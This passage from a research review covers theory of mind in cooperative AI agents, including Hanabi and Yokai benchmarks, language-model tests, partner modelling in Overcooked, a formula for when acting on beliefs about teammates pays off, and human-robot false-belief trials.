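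Ruhdorfer and colleagues had five people play 25 games in total. They won 95% of the games, and in 65% of games they won by ending early. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of games out of 25, so these figures are only a rough guide. The best artificial agent won 71.8% of its games with a memory aid that kept showing it the colour of every card it had looked at. The best agent without the aid, ToMTrack, won 48.3%. Neither agent ever won by ending a game early.

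ToMTrack has a memory, an output trained to predict the true colour of every card, and an input that describes the last action. With the memory alone, the agent won 43.5% of its games. Adding only the colour predictions lowered this to 41.2%, and adding only the action input lowered it to 31.2%, so the two additions helped only in combination. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for accurate colour predictions, an idea loosely based on Oguntola and colleagues' work, but those agents barely learned to play.

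They then tested the inference that Maya made. They set up positions in which an agent could complete a colour group only if it had understood its partner's last move. They used agents trained with Other-Play, which had coordinated best with new partners, and ranked all possible actions by the probability each agent gave them. The move that required the inference ranked 87th on average for the agent with the memory aid and 99th for ToMTrack. Mistakes such as putting different colours together ranked higher, at about 30th. The agents may have met few positions like these in training, but the result is still poor evidence that they understood their partners.

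### High scores with familiar partners

In 2025, only some of the weaker agents won by ending early, in at most about 2% of their games and apparently by guessing. This changed in a later paper with the same main title, *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (2026), in which Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues trained new agents with the memory aid. The table gives the new agents' average scores and the percentage of games they won by ending early.

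| Training method | Self-play score | Won by ending early | Cross-play score | Won by ending early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 89% | 1.6 | 18% |
| High entropy bonus | 7.5 | 95% | 4.1 | 50% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 84% | 4.8 | 63% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 77% | 2.8 | 53% |

The earlier failure probably had much to do with training. Encouraging agents to explore more raised Other-Play's rate of successful early endings in self-play from 32% to 84%. Network design mattered too. With one extra layer before the output, agents scored exactly 4.0, so they played the full eight turns perfectly but never stopped early. The 2025 networks had four layers in that position. An agent can therefore fail a test because it never discovered a strategy, whether or not it could have made the necessary inference.

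Both papers propose the rate of successful early endings as a measure of theory of mind. By that measure, three of the four methods in the table beat the human players by a wide margin in self-play. But the rate for agents trained by ordinary self-play fell from 89% to 18% with new partners, so most of their success came from private conventions. With new partners, they ended about a third of their games early and lost half of those. The human players, who had played only one practice round together, never lost a game that they ended early.

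Many of the conventions seem to have depended on location. Agents might always gather the first colour they find in the same corner, for example. When Other-Play shuffled only the colours, agents won by ending early in 97% of self-play games but only 24% of cross-play games. When it rotated only the board, the cross-play rate was 63%, the same as when it did both. The high entropy bonus, which had worked best in Hanabi, did worse here than Other-Play.

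Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the colour of each card from the agents' internal states. In self-play, the probes did better than chance for every method, but for cards the agent had not looked at, they did so only for Other-Play and off-belief learning. Agents trained with the two methods that scored highest in self-play usually stopped at the right time, but a linear probe could not find their beliefs about unseen cards. A code such as "stop when my partner puts a hint there" would produce this result, but the agents could also store their beliefs in a more complicated form.

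The probes became less accurate in cross-play. This could mean that agents lose track of the cards when an unfamiliar partner moves them. But the researchers had trained the probes on self-play, so the probes may have failed to detect the same information in a different form. All these probes tested for beliefs about the cards rather than beliefs about what the partner believed.

Larger games were much harder. With three players and the memory aid, agents trained by ordinary self-play won by ending early in 64% of games with familiar partners and almost none with new ones. Agents with a high entropy bonus ended the game on the first move, which wins by luck about 4% of the time. With four players, or with two players and the full sixteen cards, agents did badly even in self-play. Without the memory aid, the best of the new two-player agents won by ending early about 1% of the time.

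### Language models

Experimenters usually test language models by giving them a short story and asking what a character thinks or will do. Doering and colleagues summarise the early results. Some researchers reported that the models did well on false-belief stories, but Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that slight changes to the stories could make the models fail. Several other teams found between 2022 and 2024 that models scored below people.

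A small change to the story could expose a shortcut. Suppose Anne moves Sally's marble from the basket to the box as usual, but the box is glass, so Sally sees the marble when she comes back and looks in the box. A model that has only learned how this well-known story goes would still answer "the basket". Those failures were in models that are now several generations old, and they don't show how a model from late 2026 would answer.

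Such questions are also limited in what they can test, however well a model answers them. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into two steps. The first is to decide whether a situation calls for reasoning about someone's mind at all, and how deeply. A question like "Where will Sally look?" leaves little of this for the model to decide. But an assistant asked for the quickest way to a pharmacy has to decide for itself whether to consider that the user may be wrong about when it closes.

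In late 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested current models on tasks that leave this decision to them. As in Hanabi, each model wrote a program that then played on its own. In nine-card Yōkai with the memory aid, programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, and programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0 in both. A pair that always plays to the end can't score more than 4, so these programs must often have ended games early and won.

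Without the aid, the programs scored 6.5 and 6.9 in cross-play, while the human players scored 5.7. The comparison favors the programs, because a program can store every card it sees, while a person has to remember them. But memory alone does not explain the result, since agents trained by reinforcement learning did worse with new partners even when they had the aid. With sixteen cards and the aid, both models' programs scored 8.0 in cross-play, whereas ordinary self-play training had scored zero.

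The programs also did well in Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which some kitchens force partners to establish a convention while they play. Chirra and colleagues compared the programs with four earlier training methods in two such kitchens. None of the four methods averaged more than 23 points in cross-play, while Fable's programs averaged 172 and 218. Astra's programs also beat all four methods in all six of the game's standard kitchens. Astra had probably not memorised solutions to those kitchens, because it could not name any of them when asked.

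These abilities are recent. Chirra and colleagues note that in an earlier 2026 study, programs written by older models such as GPT-5.2 coordinated poorly even in simple tasks, though the models had only one attempt at writing each program. Chirra and colleagues also found that when models were asked for programs that would score well with copies of themselves, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, because these models were better at exploiting private conventions.

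The programs are ordinary code, so researchers can read how they treat a partner. Chirra and colleagues found programs that predict a partner's responses, signal a convention, detect when the partner departs from it and then switch to another. Some of this could work without representing the partner's beliefs. A simple rule such as "if my partner twice fails to respond to my signal, try the other signal" would work with many strangers.

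### Is a good enough shortcut theory of mind?

If such a rule worked with every partner in every situation, it is not clear that anything would be missing. Rabinowitz and colleagues judged theory of mind by how useful its predictions are, and people may rely on shortcuts too. In their introduction to the 2026 workshop volume, Alon and colleagues ask whether good performance is enough if researchers can understand how the system works and rely on it. They also report that the psychologist Geoff Bird, a speaker at the workshop, called for abandoning inadequate tests and described generalisation across contexts as the core of theory of mind.

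The objection has force because a shortcut has to become more like a representation of beliefs to work in a wide range of cases. The rule "people look for a thing where they last saw it" correctly predicts where Sally will look for her marble, but fails if Anne phones to tell her that she has moved it. Adding "or where someone last told them it was" fixes that case, but not one where Sally knows that Anne is a liar. A rule that handled all such cases would have to keep track of what Sally had seen, what she had heard and whom she trusted. It would also have to predict more than where she looks, such as what she would tell a friend and whether an empty basket would surprise her. There would then be little reason to deny that the rule represents her beliefs.

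So the disagreement is mostly about how far an agent's success extends. The Yōkai agents trained by reinforcement learning relied on shortcuts that often failed with a new partner in the same game. The programs written by language models work with many more partners, but Chirra and colleagues tested them only with other programs and bots, in games with fixed rules and a known score.

With people, it is also harder to find out where a shortcut fails. Doering and colleagues point out that without knowing people's true beliefs, a researcher can't distinguish a model that infers beliefs from one that has learned something that only correlates with them. The difference matters when Ruth's assistant has to decide whether to tell her that the pharmacy is closed, because that decision depends on what she believes. It may not matter if the only aim is to predict where she will walk.

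## When does a more accurate model of others make a team do better?

An agent can have accurate beliefs about its partner without playing any better. To benefit, it has to use those beliefs to predict what the partner will do, choose an action based on that prediction, and abandon that action if the partner changes its behaviour. Language models have failed at each of these steps after succeeding at the one before.

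### From a correct prediction to a sensible move

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. It measures adaptation by regret, which is how much less reward an agent earns than it would with the best possible response to its actual partner.

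Their simplest test was 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play would have an average regret of 1 per round. The open model Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. Had it played the counter to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Its actual regret was 0.97, close to that of random play, which is the safest strategy against a perfect opponent but makes no sense against one that never changes its move.

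Llama 3 70B, a newer model, did worse than a simple learning algorithm even when Riemer and colleagues gave it the opponent's next move in advance. Its regret was 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising reward. The algorithm's regret was 0.08, although it started without knowing the payoffs. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the model's difficulty to reasoning over a long record of past rounds.

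A model can also play well despite predicting its opponent poorly. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted just 64% of the opponent's moves when asked. All these models are now old, and the Hanabi and Yōkai programs that Chirra and colleagues tested show that current models can write code that adapts to many partners. Still, the older models' results are a good reason not to treat a prediction score as a measure of how well an agent will adapt.

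*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a gap one step earlier, between recognising a belief and predicting behaviour from it. On one set of stories, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%, so much of the failure came from not using what it could already recognise. Worked examples raised prediction accuracy to 66.0% but lowered the model's accuracy at judging the character's behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

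### Acting on a belief too late

In a longer task, an agent may make a good choice and then stick to it after it has stopped making sense. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) studied this in a cooking game in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. A language model picks a job, such as washing plates, and a simple controller carries it out over many steps, during which the partner may switch to the same job. They take the decision points at which the agent has correctly identified what its partner is doing, and define the belief-action gap as the share of these at which the agent still chooses or continues a job that does not complement the partner's.

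Their agent keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(job | actions) ∝ P(job) × P(action 1 | job) × P(action 2 | job) × …

The starting probabilities come from the jobs the partner has already finished. The likelihoods come from the agent's own controller, so the agent assumes its partner would do each job much as the agent itself would.

The agent interrupts its own job only when the partner's recent actions contradict its estimate of what job the partner is doing. By default, actions contradict the estimate if their likelihood under that job is below 0.04. The agent must also have held the estimate for at least three updates, with a probability of at least 0.65, and must not have interrupted itself in the previous six steps. These conditions keep it from reacting to every odd movement. Once it interrupts, it asks the language model for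 a new plan.

| Kitchen | Partner's job identified: new agent | Comparison agent | Belief-action gap: new agent | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 79% | 78% | 20% | 41% |
| Ring | 71% | 71% | 28% | 38% |
| Forced Coordination | 61% | 60% | 42% | 47% |

The two agents tracked what their partner was doing about equally well, but the new agent acted on that information more often. Goel and colleagues label the comparison agent inconsistently, sometimes as ProAgent, an earlier system, and sometimes as their own agent without interruptions. The second comparison would be fairer because the two agents would differ only in whether they used interruptions.

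A separate experiment tested the effect of interruptions more directly, using one group of partners in the open kitchen. The full agent, which could interrupt itself and included its belief in the language model's prompt, scored 1,533 points. It scored 1,405 with interruptions alone, 1,190 with the belief in the prompt alone, and 1,080 with neither. Using the belief to trigger interruptions therefore helped more than including it in the prompt. Agents using other rules for when to replan scored about as much in this setting, but they requested a new plan between 43 and 169 times per game instead of twice.

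With another group of partners in the same kitchen, however, the full agent earned only 337 points, while an agent that replanned every ten steps earned 515. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also beat the language-model agents in most settings. In Forced Coordination, where the planner was weak, the full agent averaged no more than 45 points with any group of partners. All the partners were trained policies, and Goel and colleagues say that tests with people remain to be done.

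### Partners that predict each other

A team can benefit when one agent models the others, but lose that benefit when every agent does. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a repeated game in which two players score only when they choose different options. In one version, two agents without theory of mind scored 0 out of 75. When one of them predicted the other's choice and took the opposite option, they scored 75. When both did this, they scored 0 again, because each avoided a choice the other was no longer going to make. To prevent this, they propose an agent that estimates how deeply its partner reasons by checking which depth of reasoning has best predicted the partner's past moves.

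In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of one language model eight targets to take, and the two agents could not communicate. For targets that both agents had to choose at the same moment, they predicted each other's choices with more than 90% accuracy, but adding prediction lowered the success rate from 97% to 87%. For targets that required them to split up, their predictions were right only about 30% of the time, but adding prediction raised the success rate from 41% to 73%.

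Agents that had to meet usually did so by picking the most obvious target, and predicting each other only gave them a reason to pick a different one. Agents that had to separate needed something to send them to different targets, and even a wrong prediction could do that. Yuan and colleagues got better results without predictions by having each agent work out from the scene whether a target called for meeting or splitting up, then use its assigned label, "Leader" or "Follower", to find its own part. These agents succeeded in 99.6% of episodes overall, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted each other.

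### How accurate is accurate enough?

An agent that doubts its model of others can often fall back on a policy that doesn't use one. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, worked out when acting on the model is better than this. They put the benefit B on a scale where 0 is the score of the policy without beliefs and 1 is the score of an agent whose beliefs are all correct. Let a be the share of beliefs that are right, and let ℓ be the payoff from acting on a wrong belief when acting on a right one pays 1. If these payoffs simply add up, then

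B = a + (1 − a)ℓ

When ℓ is negative, B is zero where a = (1 − a)|ℓ|. Solving for a gives the break-even accuracy:

a* = |ℓ| / (1 + |ℓ|)

Below a*, the team would do better to ignore the model. If ℓ is zero or positive, a wrong belief does no harm and there is no such threshold.

Suppose Ruth's assistant believes she doesn't know that the pharmacy is closed. If it tells her and she already knew, that might do a tenth as much harm as a useful warning does good. Telling her then helps on average if such beliefs are right more than 9% of the time (0.1/1.1). If the assistant instead acts on the same belief and evidence by redirecting her taxi to another pharmacy, a mistake might do four times as much harm as a correct guess does good, so such beliefs would have to be right more than 80% of the time (4/5).

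Beaumaster and Schrater measured the threshold in three simulated tasks. In each, they gave the team beliefs with a known error rate and varied the penalty for a wrong action.

| Task | Hidden fact about teammates | Cost of a wrong action | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning 12 workers to tasks | Which of ten rules each worker follows | From a wasted round to losing the worker for several rounds | 65.5% to 77.9% |
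| Forming groups to collect food | Each agent's level, which determines what a group can collect | A penalty for failed attempts, from 0 to 1 | 32% to 64% |
| Hanabi with four players | Which of two hint conventions each player uses | From five lives to one | 62.1% to 84.5% |

In the assignment task, the formula fitted the measurements closely. Its thresholds imply that a wrong belief hurt the team 1.9 times as much as a right one helped it when mistakes were least harmful, and 3.5 times as much when they were most harmful.

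Some errors, however, never lead to the penalised outcome. When the coordinator confused two rules about the same type of task, the worker still got a suitable assignment, and the threshold for such errors stayed at 26.1% however severe the penalty was. An overall accuracy figure mixes these errors with the penalised ones. Beaumaster and Schrater trained seven classifiers to infer the workers' rules, and all of them fell below the overall accuracy threshold, at 42% to 53%. Yet acting on the classifiers' beliefs beat doing nothing in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and penalty, because fewer than 0.4% of their errors involved the wrong type of task.

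Highly accurate judgments about others can also be worse than no judgments at all. In the negotiation game Diplomacy, players who judged whether messages were lies were right 91.4% of the time. They would have been right 94.9% of the time if they had trusted every message. Acting on their suspicions would have been better only if believing a lie did more than six times as much harm as a false accusation.

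### When errors coincide

The formula treats each belief separately, but a team acts on many beliefs at once, and often several of them are wrong for the same reason. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the task fails when any belief is wrong or only when all of them are. If two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one is wrong 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time, and both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the errors always occur together, both figures are 20%.

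| The job fails if | Independent errors | Errors that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| either belief is wrong | 36% | 20% |
| both beliefs are wrong | 4% | 20% |

When a job needs two beliefs to be right, one error makes it fail and a second does no further damage. Beaumaster and Schrater say that the damage overlaps, and in this case it is better for the errors to occur together. If one belief is a backup for the other, the job fails only when both are wrong. The damage then compounds, and it is worse for the errors to occur together because the backup is lost when it is needed. Accuracy is 80% in both cases. They proved that if wrong beliefs interact in either way, and acting on them can do harm, no rule based on accuracy alone gives the right answer for every model of teammates.

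Hanabi players can mostly back each other up, because any player who reads a teammate's convention correctly can give the hint that saves an important card. With five lives, giving all observers the same belief about each teammate raised the break-even accuracy from 62% to 73%. At 70% accuracy, a team with independent errors gained 0.26 on the benefit scale, while a team with shared errors lost 0.09. Public beliefs spare Hanabi players from guessing what the others think, but when the public belief about a teammate is wrong, every player shares the error.

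### Copies of a model make the same mistakes

A developer who wants backups might run several copies of a good language model. To test this approach, Beaumaster and Schrater gave five models records of the first two rounds of 250 Hanabi games, explained both hint conventions, and asked which convention each player used. They treated three separate answers from one model as three observers of the same teammate.

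For teammates who had received a hint, and so had given some evidence of their convention, an individual observer's error rate fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11% with Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that all three observers were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%, whereas it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15% if their errors had been independent. GPT-5.4-mini was added to the study later, but the pattern also holds among the four Claude models, for which Beaumaster and Schrater had predicted it in advance. From the least to the most accurate Claude model, individual error fell from 26% to 11%, and the chance that all three observers were wrong fell from 13% to 9%.

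They convert this into an effective number of observers, n, which is the number of independent observers who would all be wrong equally often:

n = ln(chance that all three are wrong) / ln(chance that one is wrong)

Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were as useful as 1.64 independent observers, while three copies of Opus 5.5 were as useful as only 1.11, so the second and third copies of Opus 5.5 added very little. A better model makes fewer of the errors that vary between answers, so most of its remaining errors are ones that every copy makes. When one answer was wrong, three further answers from the same model were all wrong 41% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 78% of the time for Opus 5.5.

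Having Opus 5.5 think for longer used 13 times as many tokens per answer but made it no more accurate about these teammates. Mixing models helped somewhat. Observers drawn from four Claude models were individually less accurate than copies of Opus 5.5, but all three observers were wrong at once 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the copies. Mixing models can't remove all of these shared errors, because some situations are hard for every model.

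People also tend to be wrong together. In data from a forecasting tournament, three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Forecasters who could see their teammates' predictions were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters from different teams. Those who had only received the same training were not wrong together more often. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, so this doesn't prove that seeing one another's forecasts caused the shared errors.

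### Testing what the errors do together

Beaumaster and Schrater propose to judge a model of teammates by what its errors would cost in a particular use. Their test, the Blind-Spot Gate, estimates the benefit of acting on the model as

b₀ + the sum of qᵤ × cᵤ over all beliefs + the sum of pᵤᵥ × Iᵤᵥ over all pairs

b₀ is the benefit when every belief is right. For a single belief u, qᵤ is how often it is wrong, and cᵤ is the change in benefit when it alone is wrong. For two beliefs u and v, pᵤᵥ is how often both are wrong, and Iᵤᵥ is the further change when they are wrong together. The values of cᵤ and Iᵤᵥ come from replaying simulated games with one or two wrong beliefs inserted, and qᵤ and pᵤᵥ come from the model's own record. The model passes the gate if the total is above zero.

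Suppose a team gains 1 if either of two beliefs is right and loses 7 if both are wrong. A single error doesn't change the payoff, so both c terms are zero, and I is −8. If each belief is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. The estimate is then 1 − 0.04 × 8 = 0.68, which passes the gate. If the errors always coincide, the estimate is 1 − 0.20 × 8 = −0.6, which fails it.

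They tried the gate on 57 combinations of language models and game settings. They estimated the terms from a random half of the games, checked the decisions on the other half, and repeated this with 20 different splits. An accuracy threshold approved at least one clearly harmful combination in every split, and 3.2 on average, while the gate approved none. When they left out the measured tendency of errors to coincide, the gate approved clearly harmful combinations in 13 of the 20 splits. The full gate also rejected more helpful combinations than the accuracy threshold did, an average of 9.3 per split compared with 7.5, though most of the ones it rejected were close calls.

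They developed the gate on these same combinations, so their tests on other models are better evidence. On the seven worker classifiers, judging by accuracy meant rejecting everything, which lost an average of 0.479 on the benefit scale, while the gate's decisions lost 0.004. On a Bayesian model of Hanabi conventions, judging by accuracy led to approving something clearly harmful in 17 of 20 splits, compared with one split for the gate.

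Beaumaster and Schrater registered 73 predictions before running their tests. Of these, 48 held, 3 partly held, 21 failed and 1 went unscored. They wrongly predicted that the gate would approve nothing clearly harmful on the Bayesian model. They also expected shared errors to help in Hanabi with a single life, where any misreading can end the game, but the loss of backups cancelled out the gain. Finally, they expected the gate to improve if it also accounted for three beliefs about one teammate being wrong together, but at 250 games the estimates of that effect were too noisy to help. The main claims about costs and shared errors mostly rest on predictions that held, but the failure of more than a quarter of the predictions suggests that the theory predicts the direction of an effect better than its details.

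The gate becomes unreliable when a model makes more than about four errors per game, because the gate ignores interactions among three or more beliefs. It is also mainly useful before much testing is possible. With up to 20 games of data, it made better decisions than letting the team play with the model and measuring the score. The two methods did equally well at 40 games, and direct measurement did better from 80. The gate also needs a simulator in which experimenters can set specific wrong beliefs, and a record of how often the model is wrong. Both are available in Hanabi, where the experimenters assigned the conventions themselves, but they are much harder to obtain when the beliefs are about what a person thinks or wants.

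A simpler precaution worked well in Hanabi. Beaumaster and Schrater had players withhold any hint that depended on a teammate's convention until they had some evidence of that convention. After watching one round, teams that acted on every belief did worse than teams with no beliefs, losing between 0.18 and 0.74 on the benefit scale, while teams that waited for evidence gained at least 0.30.

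## How well do agents model human partners?

Most of the agents described so far played only with other programs. A person has habits that no training partner had, makes mistakes, and may change strategy after briefly watching the agent. Since 2019, researchers have studied how agents cope with human partners mainly by pairing them with people in the cooking game Overcooked.

### Why self-play fails with people

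Agents trained by self-play had beaten expert human players at Go and StarCraft by 2019. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explained why this success does not carry over to teamwork. An opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that expects perfect play, and in one of their examples the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. But if the agent expects a perfect partner, the partner's mistakes hurt both of them. In the matching cooperative example, it expects 8 points and gets 1.

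Self-play agents also formed arbitrary conventions, as they do in Hanabi. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, so an agent would wait there for soup while the person was filling the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their convention was that everyone walked round in the same direction, and an agent would keep bumping into its human partner until the person gave way.

In Carroll and colleagues' version of Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained networks to predict a player's next action from the situation, a method called behaviour cloning. Such a network only copies what players do and, unlike the noisily rational model, has no representation of what they want. One network, trained on half the recordings,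 became the practice partner for a reinforcement learning agent. Another, trained on the other half, stood in for a person in simulated tests.

The imitations were crude and sometimes got stuck repeating one action, so Carroll and colleagues made them move at random after three steps in the same place. They still predicted people's actions much better than self-play agents did. In simulation, an agent that had practised with an imitation scored far higher with the stand-in for a human partner than agents trained only with one another.

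The trial with real people gave a weaker result. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than both types trained without it in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant only after Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which people did nothing, stopped early or seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, its lead over self-play agents was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the simulated stand-in could not do.

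Another possible explanation for the improvement is that an erratic practice partner exposes an agent to more situations, which might help whether or not the partner resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but later work suggests that variety can help a great deal even without human data.

### Practising with many partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of training. The separate runs gave the agents different habits, and the earlier versions supplied less skilled partners. The researchers then trained a new agent to play well with all 96. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

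The agent cooperated much better when it had practised with less skilled partners as well as fully trained ones. When its partner was a network that imitated people, the team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 if the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents, and after every second game said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups overall, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a model of human play. It also obstructed people less. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

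This was not a strong test of human models, though, because the model had learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen. The trial shows that training with varied partners works better than training with a human model built from so little data. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. People preferred playing with agents trained with the human model over agents from a population that had trained together, although the two groups delivered about the same number of soups.

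### Does variety replace a model of the person?

The Fictitious Co-Play agent has a memory, so it can infer something about its current partner. But it can learn to recognise only the kinds of difference it encountered in training. Although its training partners varied in skill and habits, they had all learned from the same reward, so none had unusual goals.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen that serves both onion and tomato soup, where a person who dislikes onions picks up only tomatoes. The agent ignores this and adds onions to the person's pot, which makes the soup worthless. Strouse and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation in their method, which needs a known, fixed reward and does not infer what people prefer.

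Like Ni and colleagues' networks, an agent that only predicted the person's next action couldn't tell a dislike of onions from a mistaken belief that they had run out. The difference matters because the agent should make tomato soup for someone who dislikes onions, but point out the onions to someone who thinks they have run out. As Doering and colleagues argue, a model that predicts behaviour without representing beliefs and desires can't answer causal questions, such as what this person would do if they knew about the onions.

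Predicting an action, inferring a belief and inferring what someone values are separate problems, and Overcooked mostly tests action prediction. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that both players can see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty comes only from the partner's behaviour. A player may overlook something, but the standard game doesn't hide any information that could leave a partner with a false belief.

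### Adapting during the game

Later agents are better at adjusting to how a particular person plays. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), researchers trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, then tested it and three other agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent with which people scored higher than they did with an expert human partner, where they averaged 3.25.

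People can also change strategy halfway through a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent designed to detect this. The researchers trained a network on games between artificial agents to summarise a stretch of play in eight numbers and predict the player's next 50 actions. They grouped similar summaries into strategy types, eleven of them in one kitchen, and trained TALENTS to play with each type.

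During a game, TALENTS uses each type to predict its partner's next action. If a type gave probability p to the action the partner then took, its weight changes in two steps:

1. Multiply the old weight by p^η, then rescale the weights of all K types so that they add up to 1.
2. Replace each weight w with (1 − α)w + α/K.

With η = 1 and α = 0, this is Bayes' rule. The researchers used η = 0.2, so that each action counts for less, and α = 0.4, so that no type's weight gets close to zero. Suppose there are two types with equal weights, and the partner takes an action that has probability 0.8 under the first type and 0.4 under the second. Bayes' rule would raise the first type's weight to 67%, but with the researchers' settings it rises only to 52%. Even if the partner keeps acting this way, the weight never rises above about 55%. TALENTS needs only a small lead, because it plays for whichever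 type has the highest weight. If the partner then changes strategy, two actions that favour the second type just as strongly will put it ahead.

In the human trial, 119 people each played three four-minute games in a harder version of Overcooked, one with TALENTS and one with each of two other agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly more than teams with either of the others (p = 0.003 for the overall difference between agents). People also trusted TALENTS more and rated its teamwork as more fluent, but these differences were significant only compared with the simpler of the other two agents, which had trained with a varied population without sorting it into types. The researchers excluded inactive players and careless survey answers, which left about 86 people's scores and 64 people's ratings, judging by the reported statistics. They also slowed the agents to human speed, since people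 take only three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten.

In the newest trial, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained an agent with a population of partners across many computer-generated kitchens. The agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner. In the trial, 73 people played with six agents in random order, in two kitchens that the new agent had not trained in. It scored higher than each of the other five, although four of them had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

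The remaining agent had trained by self-play in many kitchens, which Carroll and colleagues had thought might work, but Zhang and colleagues found that it still formed private conventions. In a simpler foraging task with new partners and new goal locations, it did only about half as well as their agent. They also showed that their agent's internal state held information about an artificial partner's skill and next move. Removing the prediction task lowered cross-play scores, but the trial with people did not include a version of the agent without it, so whether the prediction task benefits human partners is unknown.

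Recent agents still usually do worse with people than with other agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports this from a trial with 40 people and attributes it to differences in how much the participants had played Overcooked before. All these trials used trained policies, and Chirra and colleagues did not pair their language models' programs with people.

### A robot that notices a false belief

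In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) gave people a false belief in an online task based on the Sally story. A participant and a simulated robot must tidy away a ball and a teddy bear. The participant first sees where each toy is. Fog then covers the room, and the toys swap places. When the participant tells the robot which toy to fetch first, the robot goes to that toy's old location and finds the other one.

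The robot's model combines Bayesian theory of mind with reinforcement learning. It keeps a probability distribution over where the participant thinks the toys are and which one the participant wants first. The trial compared four versions of the robot:

| What the robot considers | What it does |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | Reports the swap and asks whether to take this toy or go to the other location |
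| Beliefs only | Reports the swap and takes the toy it has found |
| Desires only | Goes where the participant chose and says it is picking up the suggested object |
| Neither | Goes to the location the participant did not choose and says it is picking up the object |

Each of the 110 participants saw one version. They rated the two robots that reported the swap as more transparent than the other two. They rated the robot that considered both beliefs and desires highest for understanding people, though not significantly higher than the robot that considered only beliefs. People trusted the beliefs-only robot most, although Angelopoulos and colleagues had expected them to trust the most transparent robot most. The only significant difference in trust was between the beliefs-only robot and the robot that considered neither beliefs nor desires.

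These ratings measure how participants perceived the robot, and its explanations were scripted. A robot with no model of the participant could have earned similar ratings by announcing every misplaced toy. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the model's inferences separately, in two constructed cases where the user wants the ball and the robot finds the bear. In the first, the user hears about the swap and sends the robot to the other location, so the model infers that the user now knows where the ball is. In the second, the user tells the robot to take the toy in front of it, and the model infers that the user still believes it is the ball. But a user who believed the robot and didn't mind which toy came first would give the same instruction, so the robot faces the same ambiguity as the observer who watched Alice walk to box B.

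Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe an earlier sushi-making study by Buehler and colleagues, which measured an effect on people's behaviour. When a robot told people about things they had missed, they became aware of them much sooner, but a human operator was secretly controlling the robot.

### Mental world modelling

Language models can track beliefs in words, without a hand-built model of each task. In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) proposed that a world model should include what the people in a scene believe, want, feel and consider acceptable. Their paper appeared at the end of July and prompted the reports on the subject in August. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review from January, credits an earlier definition of a mental world model to Fung and colleagues.

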